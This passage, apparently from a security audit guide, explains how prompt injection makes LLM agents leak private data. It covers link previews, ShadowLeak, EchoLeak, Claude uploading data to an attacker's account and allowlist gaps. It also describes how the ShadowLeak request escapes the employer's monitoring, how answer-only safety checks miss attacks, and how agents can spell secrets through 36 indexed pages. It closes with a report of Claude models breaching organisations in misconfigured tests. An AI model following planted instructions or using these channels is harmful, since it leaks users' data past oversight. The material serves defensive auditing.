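For Copilot, sensitive access and untrusted input came from S, but outbound reach came from the chat window, which belongs to D. Counting the sending tools in S therefore gives only a minimum number of outbound routes.

Messaging apps can also give an agent an outbound route. Many of them preview links in messages, which requires requesting the linked page. If an agent replies with a link that contains private data, the request sends that data to the linked site before anyone clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram. An agent's owner could therefore create an outbound route just by connecting a new chat app, without giving the agent another tool.

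*Silent Egress* (2026) tested an attack through link previews. The researchers ran an agent on their own equipment and planted instructions in the pages it previewed. The agent made a request the attacker wanted about 89% of the time, while the user saw a normal answer. Safety checks that read only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Recording the network traffic worked much better and produced no false alarms in the control runs. These rates apply to one test system, but they are a good reason for an auditor to monitor network traffic as well as the agent's replies during a dynamic check.

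Even then, the auditor has to watch the right network. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent a hostile email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to write reports. The agent searched the inbox and opened a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might find no trace of it on the employer's own computers. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

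An auditor can look for such routes by starting from the agent's output instead of its tools. For each place where the output appears, such as a chat window, a ticket or a log, the auditor checks which programs process it and whether any of them contact an outside address.

### What network limits and allowlists add

A network limit lets a computer or sandbox connect only to permitted destinations. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a complete list of tools. If an auditor overlooks a shell command that can make web requests, the limit still applies. It would also stop data from reaching an attacker's site through many of the fetchers that Zhao and colleagues' census labelled only as ingestion tools.

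But the limit has to cover the computer that makes the request. A sandbox around the agent would not have stopped EchoLeak, whose request came from the user's chat window, and an employer's firewall would not have stopped ShadowLeak. A company may need one limit for the agent, another for the browser that displays its answers, and a third that only the vendor can set.

An allowlist also doesn't show who will receive the data at a permitted destination. Rehberger demonstrated this with Claude, which can run code in a sandbox. The default network settings allowed the sandbox to contact Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use its models and store files. Anthropic already handles the user's data, but other people have Anthropic accounts too, and Rehberger got Claude to upload the data to his, as TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*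 reports. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration*, published in March 2026, describes another leak through Anthropic's file storage, which worked in a default Claude session with no added tools or MCP servers.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recommends that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This is stricter than an allowlist of domains, which would also let Claude reach other customers' accounts on the same service. Any permitted site where strangers can hold accounts has the same problem. For example, a coding agent usually needs access to GitHub, and the Pacman attack published private data there without contacting any other site.

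An auditor therefore has to check each entry on an allowlist separately:

- Does the trusted owner still control the domain? At Salesforce, it did not.
- Does the service forward requests to other addresses? The Teams service did.
- Can an outsider read what arrives there? Anyone could with the logging service on Antigravity's list, and Rehberger could with his own Anthropic account.

Allowlist entries that cover many sites need particular care. PromptArmor warns Salesforce customers against patterns that would permit any site that hosts content from the public.

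Reddy and Gujral expect a strict content security policy or an allowlist of addresses to stop an attack like EchoLeak, but they did not reproduce the attack or test any defences. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's existing content security policy through a service that the policy permitted, so a policy would have to be stricter than that one to stop the attack.

Some companies restrict where outgoing requests can go and also inspect them for private data. An attacker can split the data across several requests so that no single request looks suspicious. In the tests for *Silent Egress*, splitting the data reduced one measure of successful leaks by 73%, so inspection may still help by forcing attackers to use a less reliable method. It works better if the inspector considers all of a session's requests together.

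### Vendors' controls on outbound links

OpenAI now judges individual URLs instead of whole sites. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A short list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

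OpenAI instead uses a crawler, a program that collects the addresses of public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. When an agent tries to open an address automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has already collected that exact address. If it has, the address probably doesn't contain the user's private data, and the agent may open it. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI says a similar check covers its Atlas browser and Deep Research.

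If an attacker tells the agent to add a customer's phone number to the end of a trusted site's URL, an allowlist of sites would let the request through. OpenAI's check should not, because the crawler would not have seen that URL. The check does nothing about hostile text on the pages the agent is allowed to open, so the agent still receives untrusted input.

Some data can still leak through the agent's choice of public pages. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* explains that an attacker needs only 36 pages that the crawler has already found, one for each letter and digit. The agent can spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper. Ayush Paul made Claude do much the same with nested links.

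Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would make spelling harder, since most words and numbers repeat characters, but it would not close the route. Even if the attacker sees only which of the 36 pages the agent opened, and not the order, the number of possible combinations is

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so one session could in theory reveal a complete phone number. The model would have to follow a complicated code, which makes the attack less reliable. But an attacker with thousands of indexed pages could use a simpler code in which each common word has its own page.

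A control also has to be in every version of a product. Rehberger first reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added its first protection that December. He later found that the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked it. An auditor who has tested the website should repeat the test in each app that employees use.

Glean, which sells AI search for workplaces, checks where each link in an answer came from. Its software keeps a link if the user supplied it, a trusted tool returned it or it leads to a trusted domain. Administrators can have the rest removed, including any link that the model made up. An address with private data added to it would normally count as made up, because no tool had returned it. But the exception for trusted domains brings back the problems of an allowlist, since a made-up address on a trusted domain would still pass.

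According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, developers using the version of the Antigravity agent that runs on Google's servers can set network rules when they create the agent's sandbox. These rules are a control outside the model, but developers have to choose suitable ones, and the rules do not cover the program that later displays the agent's output.

There is little public evidence of how well these controls work. OpenAI explained the reasoning behind its check when it announced it, but didn't report how many attacks it stopped. An organisation can test its own agent by putting a made-up secret in a file and asking the agent to include it in a link or image address on the organisation's server. If the secret appears in the server's log, the agent has outbound reach, even if its settings don't show it. If the log is clean, the test shows only that the routes it tried were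 closed, so it needs to cover each app and each type of output. A block on links, for example, may not apply to images.

### Tests that were less isolated than intended

A mistaken belief about outbound reach can cause harm even when nobody is trying to steal data. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches in July 2026, and that they happened during misconfigured tests that should have kept the models away from real systems. Such a breach doesn't require hostile input, because in a cybersecurity test the testers may ask the model to break into a system. If no outsider's text was involved, an audit that flags only the combination of all three conditions would have missed the problem. Testers should therefore check the isolation separately, by trying to reach an outside address from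 inside the test environment before they start the model.
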